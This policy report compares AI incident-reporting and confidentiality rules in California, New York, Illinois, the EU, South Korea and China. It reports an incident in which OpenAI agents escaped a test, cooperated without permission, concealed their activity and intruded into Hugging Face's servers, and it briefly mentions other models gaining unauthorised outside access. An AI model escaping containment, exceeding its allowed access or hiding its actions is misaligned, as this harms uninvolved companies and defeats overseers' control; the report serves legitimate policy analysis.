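OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the agreement's scope and terms. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, so readers know roughly what is missing. One such note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

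Another weakness, unrelated to OpenAI's conditions, is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, which were too long for three people to read. The investigators caught the model making errors and tending to accept the other agents' point of view. Sol agents had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, though they noticed no case of this. Assessors should therefore trust the counts more than the descriptions of what agents wanted.

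Despite these limits, the two August reports answered many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena had listed in July. The public learned that the agents had been instructed to use only the intended solution, that similar behaviour had occurred in May, and that a security alert had finally exposed the activity. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have satisfied it with a date, a reason and a short statement.

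### What an assessor could cite

By the end of 2026, an international assessor could find these sources on the intrusion, some of them only by reputation.

| Source | What it could support | Law that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice of 16 July | An AI agent broke into a company's servers | No AI law |
| OpenAI's statement of 21 July, Black Hat talk and August reports | Dates, models and OpenAI's own explanation | No AI law |
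| Wijk and colleagues' report | Scale, cooperation and concealment from 7 to 13 July | No AI law; OpenAI agreed to it |
| OECD incident entry | The event's inclusion in an international database | No AI law |
| Cal OES's testimony | How California reads its own definition | None directly; legislators held a hearing on SB 53 |
| Virkkunen's public remarks | Subjects of the AI Office's requests | EU AI Act |
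| OpenAI's notification to the AI Office | Only that it took place | EU AI Act, if the reporting duty applied |
| Developers' answers to the AI Office | Nothing, while they remain confidential | EU AI Act |
| Any internal-use summary that covers the research model | Nothing, while it remains confidential | SB 53 |

An assessor writing an international report would do better to cite the August reports directly than to rely on the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as the organisation's official view. It dates from 21 July and notes that no customer data was stolen. OpenAI's August account adds that the agents obtained limited private data.

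Together, the public sources support the claim that AI agents can escape a test, cooperate without permission and attack an uninvolved company. They do not show how often this happens. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had had no similar incidents. Meta has since disclosed one. Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover these cases either, so a count of incidents by company would partly measure each company's willingness to disclose them.

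Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, but a lawsuit may produce more evidence. California's Attorney General opened an investigation after the intrusion and has since sued the company over its agents' cyberattacks. If the case gets far enough that the parties must exchange documents, it could establish who at OpenAI knew about the warning signs in May and what they did about them.

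## New York, Illinois and South Korea: how later laws treat sharing

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion either. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three states coordinated their laws. But the laws differ on who may read a developer's report, and New York's is much more permissive than the other two. South Korea's law covers many of the same developers but has almost no provisions on who may read reports.

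### New York's open-ended sharing clause

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that added reporting and registration duties, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The amendments also created an office to handle these duties, housed in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay the office's costs.

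The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to publish almost the same framework and transparency report as California does. New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter, while California's must describe only how the developer "approaches" it. Developers send incident reports and summaries about internal use to the new office confidentially.

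Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The office's form must cover the same four items as California's. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report. A developer needs the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, which California does not require.

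The office can also make rules, which may matter more than the deadline. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the act's examples include information after an incident. The office could therefore require a follow-up report on what caused an incident, which none of the three state laws now does. It could also ask for the model's name or the number of times a model had the opportunity to misbehave, without new legislation.

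New York exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from its freedom-of-information law. For internal-use reports, the exemption cites section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because developers assess the risks covered in these reports under the frameworks that section 1421 requires.

Section 1422(5) lets the office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and requires it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The office may consider how severe an incident was, whether the risk continues, and the need to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". It may also consider trade secrets and security, which Californian officials must "strongly consider". Only personnel "authorized to know" may access internal-use reports, whereas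 California requires a specific need to know.

The act does not define "governmental entity", but the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office both qualify in the ordinary sense. New York's legislators could have copied California's list of four recipients, as Illinois later did, but they chose a broader phrase. However, "other governmental entities" in a state law often means only American ones. The clause also exempts any report transmitted under it from New York's records law, which would not protect a report held in London. This suggests that the legislators were mainly thinking of other New York agencies.

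Sharing a file with a foreign government's AI institute therefore seems possible but legally uncertain. The office could make this clearer by defining the phrase in its rules. The UN panel has a much weaker case, since an intergovernmental body might count as governmental but a group of independent scientists probably does not. The reference to "other entities" describes whom the office may want to coordinate with and doesn't add recipients, so it doesn't help the panel either, and no clause mentions researchers.

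A foreign institute that received a file might still be unable to quote it. The act sets no conditions on what a recipient may do with a file, but the office can set its own. It would have good reason to, because the institute would be subject to its own freedom-of-information law, not New York's records law.

New York's clause could still matter beyond New York, because the largest developers will have to send summaries about internal use to California, New York and Illinois. The summaries will probably be nearly identical because the duties are nearly identical. California's restrictions cover only the copy California receives, so New York could still share its own. Developers may respond by writing every copy as cautiously as they would for the state with the fewest limits on sharing.

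### Illinois's audits and closed files

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 but doesn't require large frontier developers to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Internal-use summaries go to the agency. The act gives the agency no general power to make rules, so it has less scope than New York's office to ask for more information.

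Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, and they warn that a summary is much less useful if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". In Illinois, the restriction comes from two provisions of Section 15, both following California's. Subsection (b)(2) contains the need-to-know limit, and subsection (e) lists who may receive incident reports but does not cover internal-use summaries.

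Arnold and Llerena object mainly because these summaries may contain evidence about national security, which states are poorly equipped to judge. They also argue that most of the cost of obtaining information is incurred before it reaches an official, so governments waste money if they do not share it with people who can use it. This argument applies equally to international assessors. But the information also depends on developers' willingness to write candidly, which wider sharing could reduce. Arnold and Llerena accept this to some extent, since they want clear confidentiality rules to reassure companies.

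The audit requirement is the most useful Illinois provision for assessors. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor does not have to test a model, so the requirement is narrower than Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* suggests when it identifies Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

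This check could still be valuable, because the auditor may read all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. In the earlier example of the imaginary developer, an auditor could compare the full pathogen study with the published claim that the model had stayed below the threshold. If the developer promised outside testing before every release in its framework, the auditor could also check whether that testing took place. But if the developer wrote only that it "may consider" outside testing, the auditor would have almost nothing to check.

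The audit report must describe:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls
- who carried out the audit and their conflicts of interest
- the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Assessors anywhere will then be able to cite the Illinois audit as one of the few public sources in which an outsider has checked a developer's confidential evidence. The description of the audit method should help readers judge how thorough the check was.

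The audit has several weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or remove copies. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can redact their copy too. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in Section 15, so the auditor need not look for incidents the developer failed to report unless the developer promised in its framework to report them.

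Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. Software could then collect the summaries, but they would still be difficult to compare because the act does not prescribe common fields.

Illinois and New York will both publish lists of the large frontier developers that have registered with them. An assessor who wanted the same document from every large developer could use these lists to decide whom to ask.

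### When a federal rule replaces a state report

Like California, New York and Illinois let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. The three laws differ in what the state would still receive if a developer did so.

| State | What a designated federal standard can replace | What the state still receives |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting | The developer's declaration, and internal-use summaries |
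| New York | Incident reporting | Copies of the federal incident reports, sent at the same time, and internal-use summaries |
| Illinois | The whole act, as far as the federal standard covers it | The developer's declaration, and anything the federal standard does not replace |

New York's rule is the best of these for an assessor, because its office would keep a copy it could share under New York's own sharing clause. Illinois could lose the most, including the internal-use summaries and the published audits. But Illinois sets a stricter condition for designating a federal standard, which must require equivalent outside audits. The voluntary practices that federal agencies published in late 2026 would not qualify unless backed by a requirement for equivalent audits.

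### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress could also override (pre-empt) the state laws directly, but it had not done so by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts over the previous year came from the executive branch and that none was a statute.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules can implicitly override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the President nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. The courts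 did not settle the question in Colorado's case, because the state replaced its act with a weaker one before they ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

These actions therefore pressure the states but do not release developers from filing reports, though a bill in Congress could. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These areas cover almost everything that developers send to the three states.

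The bill's effect depends on what "new" means. If it means duties that states create after the bill passes, developers would still have to file the existing reports, but California might be unable to widen its definition of an incident, and New York's office might be unable to require follow-up reports. If it means any duty that federal law does not impose, developers could stop filing with the states, and Illinois might never receive its first audit.

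Under either reading, the bill would probably not affect files that states already hold, because it restricts duties on developers, while the sharing clauses govern what officials do with documents they have. New York could therefore still share its files, but it would have very few if Congress acted in early 2027.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people more. Illinois's audit requirement would have a good chance of surviving if the federal law didn't require an audit. The Democrats take control of the House in January, so this version has better prospects there than the earlier one, but any bill also has to pass the Senate and avoid or override a presidential veto.

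Pre-emption could help international assessors. A federal agency could hold all the reports in one place and would be better able than a state office to make agreements with foreign governments. But Congress would have to write a sharing clause that allowed this. If it copied California's clause, assessors would lose New York's and gain nothing.

### South Korea's submissions to the science ministry

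South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Its safety duties, in Article 32, apply to AI that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The compute threshold is about the same as in the three US states.

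According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, developers of such AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the ministry can investigate a company if the minister suspects it has broken these rules.

The act also covers AI systems outside the country that affect Korean users or markets, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry could therefore hold risk files on American models even if Congress pre-empted state AI laws.

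In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice that would add incident reports. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a response from a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes the proposed stages:

1. The company reports the incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.
2. Within 7 days of that report, it describes its initial response.
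3. Within 15 days of the first report, it explains the cause, the scale of the harm, how it removed the remaining risk and how it will prevent a repeat.

The last stage would give the ministry much better evidence than the short statements that US states require. The draft also covers more kinds of harm, because its definition of risk includes violations of fundamental rights. BSA notes that the Korean constitution includes equality, privacy and reputation among these rights, and worries that companies would have to report minor errors. It wants the ministry to wait until a group reviewing the act has finished.

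BSA has an interest in lighter duties, but some of its objections are reasonable. A company may be unable to find the root cause of a complex incident in 15 days, and the EU's Code of Practice allows 60 days after an incident is resolved. BSA also warns that companies might assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. That would also make the results they submit under Article 32 less useful.

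Under Article 32, companies submit these results to the minister, and the article does not appear to require anyone to publish them. The act's provisions on cooperation seem unlikely to provide for sharing them abroad. In the official English list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 22 is titled "Support for international cooperation and overseas expansion" and is in the chapter on developing the AI industry, which suggests that it is meant to help exporters. No article has a title about confidentiality or sharing companies' submissions, so officials would probably have to rely on Korea's general laws on official secrets and public records.

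South Korea's AI Safety Institute is a more likely intermediary. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the institute's role as research on AI safety risks and cooperation. The institute could discuss test methods with its foreign counterparts without showing them a company's file. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the think tank ITIF recommends that the act authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use, monitor incidents and publish its findings. These powers would be more useful, because an assessor could cite the published findings without needing any sharing clause.

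### Permitted recipients under each law

The table covers confidential files only, so it leaves out the audit reports that developers must publish in Illinois.

| Law | Who may receive incident reports | Who may receive internal-use summaries or other risk files | Could an international assessor qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | No listed recipients; only personnel with a specific need to know | Probably not |
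| New York, RAISE Act | "Other governmental entities" | "Other governmental entities" | A foreign government's AI institute might; the UN panel probably not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | No listed recipients; only personnel with a specific need to know | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Authorities that apply the Act; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | The same | Only if it is a foreign regulator |
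| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The science ministry, under the draft notice; no apparent list of others | The science ministry; no apparent list of others | Depends on general Korean law |

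## China's algorithm registry and generative AI security assessments

China has collected information from AI developers for longer than any of these governments. Since March 2022, companies have had to register certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have also had to pass a second, much harder check. The CAC publishes a few lines about each product but not the rest of what companies submit.

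### The algorithm registry

The registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos an app shows. In January 2023 China extended it to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, sound, images or video. The deep synthesis rules apply to both the company that offers a service and the one that supplies the technology, according to a 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun. Baidu therefore registered its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for business customers, as the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise notes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

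Both sets of rules cover services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". These terms are vague, but they show that the legislators were thinking about what people read and how they might act together afterwards.

Companies file with the CAC's central office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells filing services, lists the documents they submit first: a business licence, the name of the person responsible for algorithm safety, and a description of how the company assesses itself and handles violations. The company then describes the algorithm. Under the recommendation rules, it has ten working days after launch to do so, which suggests that the system is a register rather than a permit scheme. Newer rules also require companies to attach proof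 of an ethics review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

The CAC released the first 30 registry entries in August 2022. One was for "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social network Weibo. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, quote the entry's explanation that Weibo ranks a topic by adding its search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplying the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". The explanation doesn't include how Weibo measures these components or how large the coefficient is. Sheehan and Du comment that an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula.

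They then found that the registry's website offered companies a user manual with screenshots of the forms, which have fields for much more information than the public entries contain.

| Subject | Weibo's public entry | What the manual asks companies to file |
|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | Three kinds of popularity and a coefficient | A section on "Algorithm Strategy", which the manual does not show |
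| Training data | No list of datasets | The name and source of every dataset, including those the company built |
| Personal data | No such declaration | Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information |
| Risks | No assessment | A security self-assessment, uploaded as a PDF, and a section on risks and their prevention |

The screenshots show the questions but not any company's answers, so they don't show how thorough the self-assessments are. The screenshots also contradict a common belief that the registry gives the Chinese government access to companies' code. Sheehan and Du doubt that officials could always understand the answers, citing a report of a meeting where ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

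The forms may have changed since then. On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the old website with a single portal for algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI filings, according to its notice that day. The public can search the portal by company, product name or filing number, according to the technology news site IThome.

### The generative AI filing

On paper, the interim measures of 2023 add very little. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for generative AI services, as the earlier rules did for other algorithms. In practice the CAC built a second system beside the first. Bit Wise pieced it together from official documents and from interviews, held between April and June 2024, with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

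1. It completes the ordinary algorithm filing, which the lawyers regard as largely a formality.
2. It submits a second filing to the CAC's office in its province. This contains a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office accounts on the unreleased model, so that officials can test it. Some lawyers said outside agencies do this work for the CAC.
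4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing, and the central office later adds it to a national list.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has described it as registration with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials treat it as a licence by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, since officials test a model before launch and can keep it offline. But the lawyers disagreed about other points, such as whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just forward the documents. The procedure was also changing at the time.

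Companies that build an app on another developer's filed model follow a simpler process. They register with the local office, and their app must display the model's name and filing number. This sometimes lets an assessor trace a consumer product to the model behind it, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

### The question banks and their pass marks

Companies prepare the self-assessment against a technical standard. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, issued the first version in February 2024 as TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. Anyone can read the 2024 text, which sets numerical thresholds:

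| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

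The last test is meant to stop companies from passing by making their chatbots refuse anything sensitive. The questions a model must answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

These requirements are more precise than anything in SB 53, which sets no pass mark, but the resulting scores are still weak evidence of how models compare. Each company writes its own question bank, so a score of 97% may reflect a safer model or easier questions. A model could give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and pass, and a mildly offensive answer counts the same as a dangerous one. The officials' own tests might correct for these problems, but their questions and results are not public.

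### Political content and catastrophic risks

The standard lists 31 risks that the main question bank must cover. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, or spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

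The 31 risks do not include help with a biological weapon, automated hacking or a model that escapes control. The 2024 text does tell companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to the use of AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no question bank or pass mark for these dangers, so a company can meet every numerical threshold without testing for them.

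The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of the recommendation and deep synthesis rules and of the draft generative AI rules. But it also found protections against price discrimination and for workers whose shifts are set by algorithms. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the officials' tests to focus mainly on content security.

The closed files would therefore add little to the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The UN panel has a broader remit and could make more use of them. A few hundred self-assessments would show how companies test for discrimination in Chinese and where their training data comes from. The keyword lists would be very good evidence of how a state shapes what chatbots say, which is probably the strongest reason to expect officials not to share them.

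### What researchers have found in the public lists

The CAC publishes running totals for generative AI. The figures below come from Cui (2025) in China Daily, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the CAC's bulletin for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered locally |
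|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The list includes foreign products. In July, Apple's AI features were among seven on-phone generative AI services in 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice that the Beijing cyberspace office reposted.

The CAC releases its lists of registered algorithms in batches. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, recorded new deep synthesis lists about every two months in 2025. The best totals come from researchers who add up the batches. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,234 deep synthesis records and 505 generative AI records in April 2025. Each record gives the product's name, its developer, the province, the date and a filing number, and some include a sentence on what the product does. One Alibaba entry is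 for an algorithm that makes videos of people dancing.

Trivium used these fields to estimate that about 2,000 companies were offering generative AI to the public, and that organisations with ties to the state had registered about 22% of the tools. Foreign companies had registered 0.5%. Trivium also sorted the tools by sector, but the sector figures are rougher because DeepSeek's model assigned the labels and Trivium then checked a sample of 500. The number of entries does not reliably indicate a company's importance. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66, while DeepSeek had three.

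In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. Five provinces accounted for over 80% of the models that companies had developed or deployed. Local subsidies explain part of this, since dozens of cities pay companies for each filing. One Shanghai district raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. A rise in the number of filings may therefore partly reflect how much local governments pay.

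Qian also points out that the lists record model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and updates generally do not appear. An assessor can confirm that DeepSeek completed a filing, but not which version officials tested or whether anyone tested the current one. The lists also omit military models, models that a company uses only internally, and services sold only abroad.

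The lists also leave out failures. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Bit Wise cautions against counting the rest as failures, because universities and research institutes had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to release them. Companies that don't pass try again, so there may be no official record of rejections to publish.

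Despite these flaws, the lists are good evidence of how widely companies have deployed generative AI and in which industries. Few countries have anything comparable, and the UN panel needs better data of this kind.

### Incident reports and other new files

Chinese authorities also receive incident reports. Under Article 14 of the interim measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Like the question banks, these reports are mainly about content.

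Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, could produce evidence closer to what assessors need. An ordinary company must report a serious incident to the provincial CAC within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must also analyse the incident's causes, harm and lessons.

The rules cover damage to networks and data, not the behaviour of AI models. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim would probably have to report the intrusion if it did enough damage. It is much less clear that the developer would have to report anything, provided its own systems still worked. The victim would know which servers the agents entered but not what instructions the agents had.

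The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and the law firm Merits & Tree described it that month as a foundation for governing AI. Its new article on AI commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision but does not require developers to file anything. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, followed in July, according to an industry bulletin from that month. These rules have already led to a new type of filing, and the CAC's latest bulletin includes one.

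### Legal barriers to sending a file abroad

If the UN panel asked the CAC for the security self-assessments of China's five leading chatbots, the first obstacle would be Article 19 of the interim measures. It requires officials, and any outside institution that helps with security assessments, to keep confidential the state secrets, trade secrets and personal information they learn, and not to provide them to others unlawfully. The recommendation rules impose a similar duty. Neither set of rules has a clause for sharing information with scientists, or one for sharing it with foreign regulators like the one in the EU's AI Act.

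The word "unlawfully" might allow sharing that another law permits, but the other laws mostly add restrictions. The Data Security Law repeats the duty of confidentiality for all state bodies. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", meaning official information that is not a state secret but whose release would have adverse effects. The political questions that officials ask a chatbot could easily fall into this category. An official can't be sure in advance how a superior would classify a document, so it is safer to refuse to share it.

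A Chinese citizen could request a self-assessment under China's freedom-of-information regulation. The agency must withhold trade secrets unless the company consents or secrecy would seriously harm the public interest, and it must withhold anything whose release would endanger national security. This resembles the EU's test, although an applicant in China would be less likely to persuade a court to overrule the regulator.

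The company could send its own copy. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, but the UN panel is neither. Export controls on "important data" are a more realistic obstacle, because a company needs the CAC's approval to send such data abroad. Since 2024, however, companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them it is or have published a notice that covers it.

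A Chinese developer could therefore probably give the UN panel a summary of its tests for biological risk without breaking these laws. It might not dare to, since the CAC also decides on its next filing. An assessor might do better to ask for a document whose release the CAC has no reason to oppose, such as the part of the self-assessment that covers discrimination.

### Openings for an assessor

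The UN panel's Chinese members can tell colleagues which documents exist, read the Chinese-language standards and research, and approach companies that would ignore a letter from UN headquarters, but they cannot order the CAC to release anything. Article 19 would also bar any member who had taken part in a security assessment from passing on what its files contained.

Chinese institutes also publish research on the dangers that the filings neglect. In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had reached the yellow zone for biological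 and chemical risks. Because the same team ran the same tests on models from both countries, an assessor can learn more about their relative danger from this report than from the registry. But the report cannot cover models that companies use only in-house.

China may eventually prefer to share information through an institution it hosts. In July 2026 governments signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to the same industry bulletin. Members could in principle agree on rules for exchanging files there, but each would still need permission under its own law.

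In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". Each statement mentions the incident channel in one sentence, without defining an incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents' summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

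*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the channel is still a concept. The United States and China had not settled who decides what counts as a serious national security threat, or whether one side can set the reporting threshold alone, and China had not clearly named an office to answer the line. The commentary links the channel to a near miss in the spring. According to CNN, an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and a senior analyst stopped the boarding operation at the last moment. Neither government has confirmed the link, which rests mainly on the order of events.

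If the channel is for that sort of incident, it will be of little use to the UN panel, whose remit excludes military AI. A high threshold would also leave out most of the incidents that assessors want to count, including near misses inside companies. Diplomats who use a crisis line also need to trust that the other side will keep the conversation private. The channel could still help indirectly. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident before using it, and if they published that definition, assessors could apply it to public reports from both countries.

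## Penalties for false statements as a guarantee of accuracy

Chinese officials test a chatbot before they let the public use it. California, New York and Illinois instead rely mostly on what developers say about their own models, and threaten to fine developers who mislead them. How much this threat adds to a statement's credibility depends on which false statements each law bans, how large the fine is and how likely a false statement is to be discovered.

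### What SB 53 forbids

In AGORA's copy of the act, frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frontier AI framework.

The ban covers statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires, including a blog post and, on a plain reading, a developer's answer to a questionnaire from the UN panel. Assessors who ask developers directly therefore get some protection, although the law doesn't mention them. But the statement has to concern catastrophic risk or the framework, so a developer could exaggerate its user numbers or understate its energy use without breaching this ban.

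The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer let three employees try a model for an afternoon and then sincerely stated that it could not help anyone build a weapon, the statement would be honest but probably not reasonable.

The ban on false statements applies to all frontier developers, but the act sets penalties only for large ones. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to address opponents' concerns.

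A large developer can owe the same penalty if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework could still be fined for not following it.

### Fines in the EU, New York and Illinois

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request. The word "incomplete" covers truthful answers that leave something out. If a provider sends a false Model Report without a formal request, the Commission would probably have to argue that the provider had breached its underlying duties, such as the duty to assess risks.

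New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's yearly outside audit covers the state's ban on false statements. The audit may deter developers more than a somewhat larger fine would, because it makes false statements more likely to be discovered.

### Whether a fine outweighs an earlier release

Suppose the imaginary developer's pathogen study had put its model above the company's own threshold for biological risk. Better safeguards would take two weeks to build. The developer could instead release the model on time and publish the false claim that it stayed below the threshold. A company that cared only about money would compare the profit from those two weeks with the expected penalty:

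expected penalty = chance of detection and proof × number of violations × fine per violation

A hypothetical large developer has revenue of $30 billion a year. Its new model would add 5% to that, and half of the extra revenue would be profit, so releasing the model two weeks earlier would be worth about $29 million. The assumed chance that someone detects and proves the lie is 10%.

| Consequence | Cost if it happens | Expected cost at 10% |
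|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Maximum in the earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | $1 million |
| New York's maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $900 million | $90 million |
| Customers worth 1% of revenue leave for a year | $150 million in lost profit | $15 million |

SB 53's $1 million fine would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught, because it takes in that much revenue in about 18 minutes. At a 10% chance of being caught, the state would have to count roughly 290 violations before the expected penalty matched the gain, and the act does not explain how to count them. The original $10 million ceiling would not have been enough to deter a single violation either.

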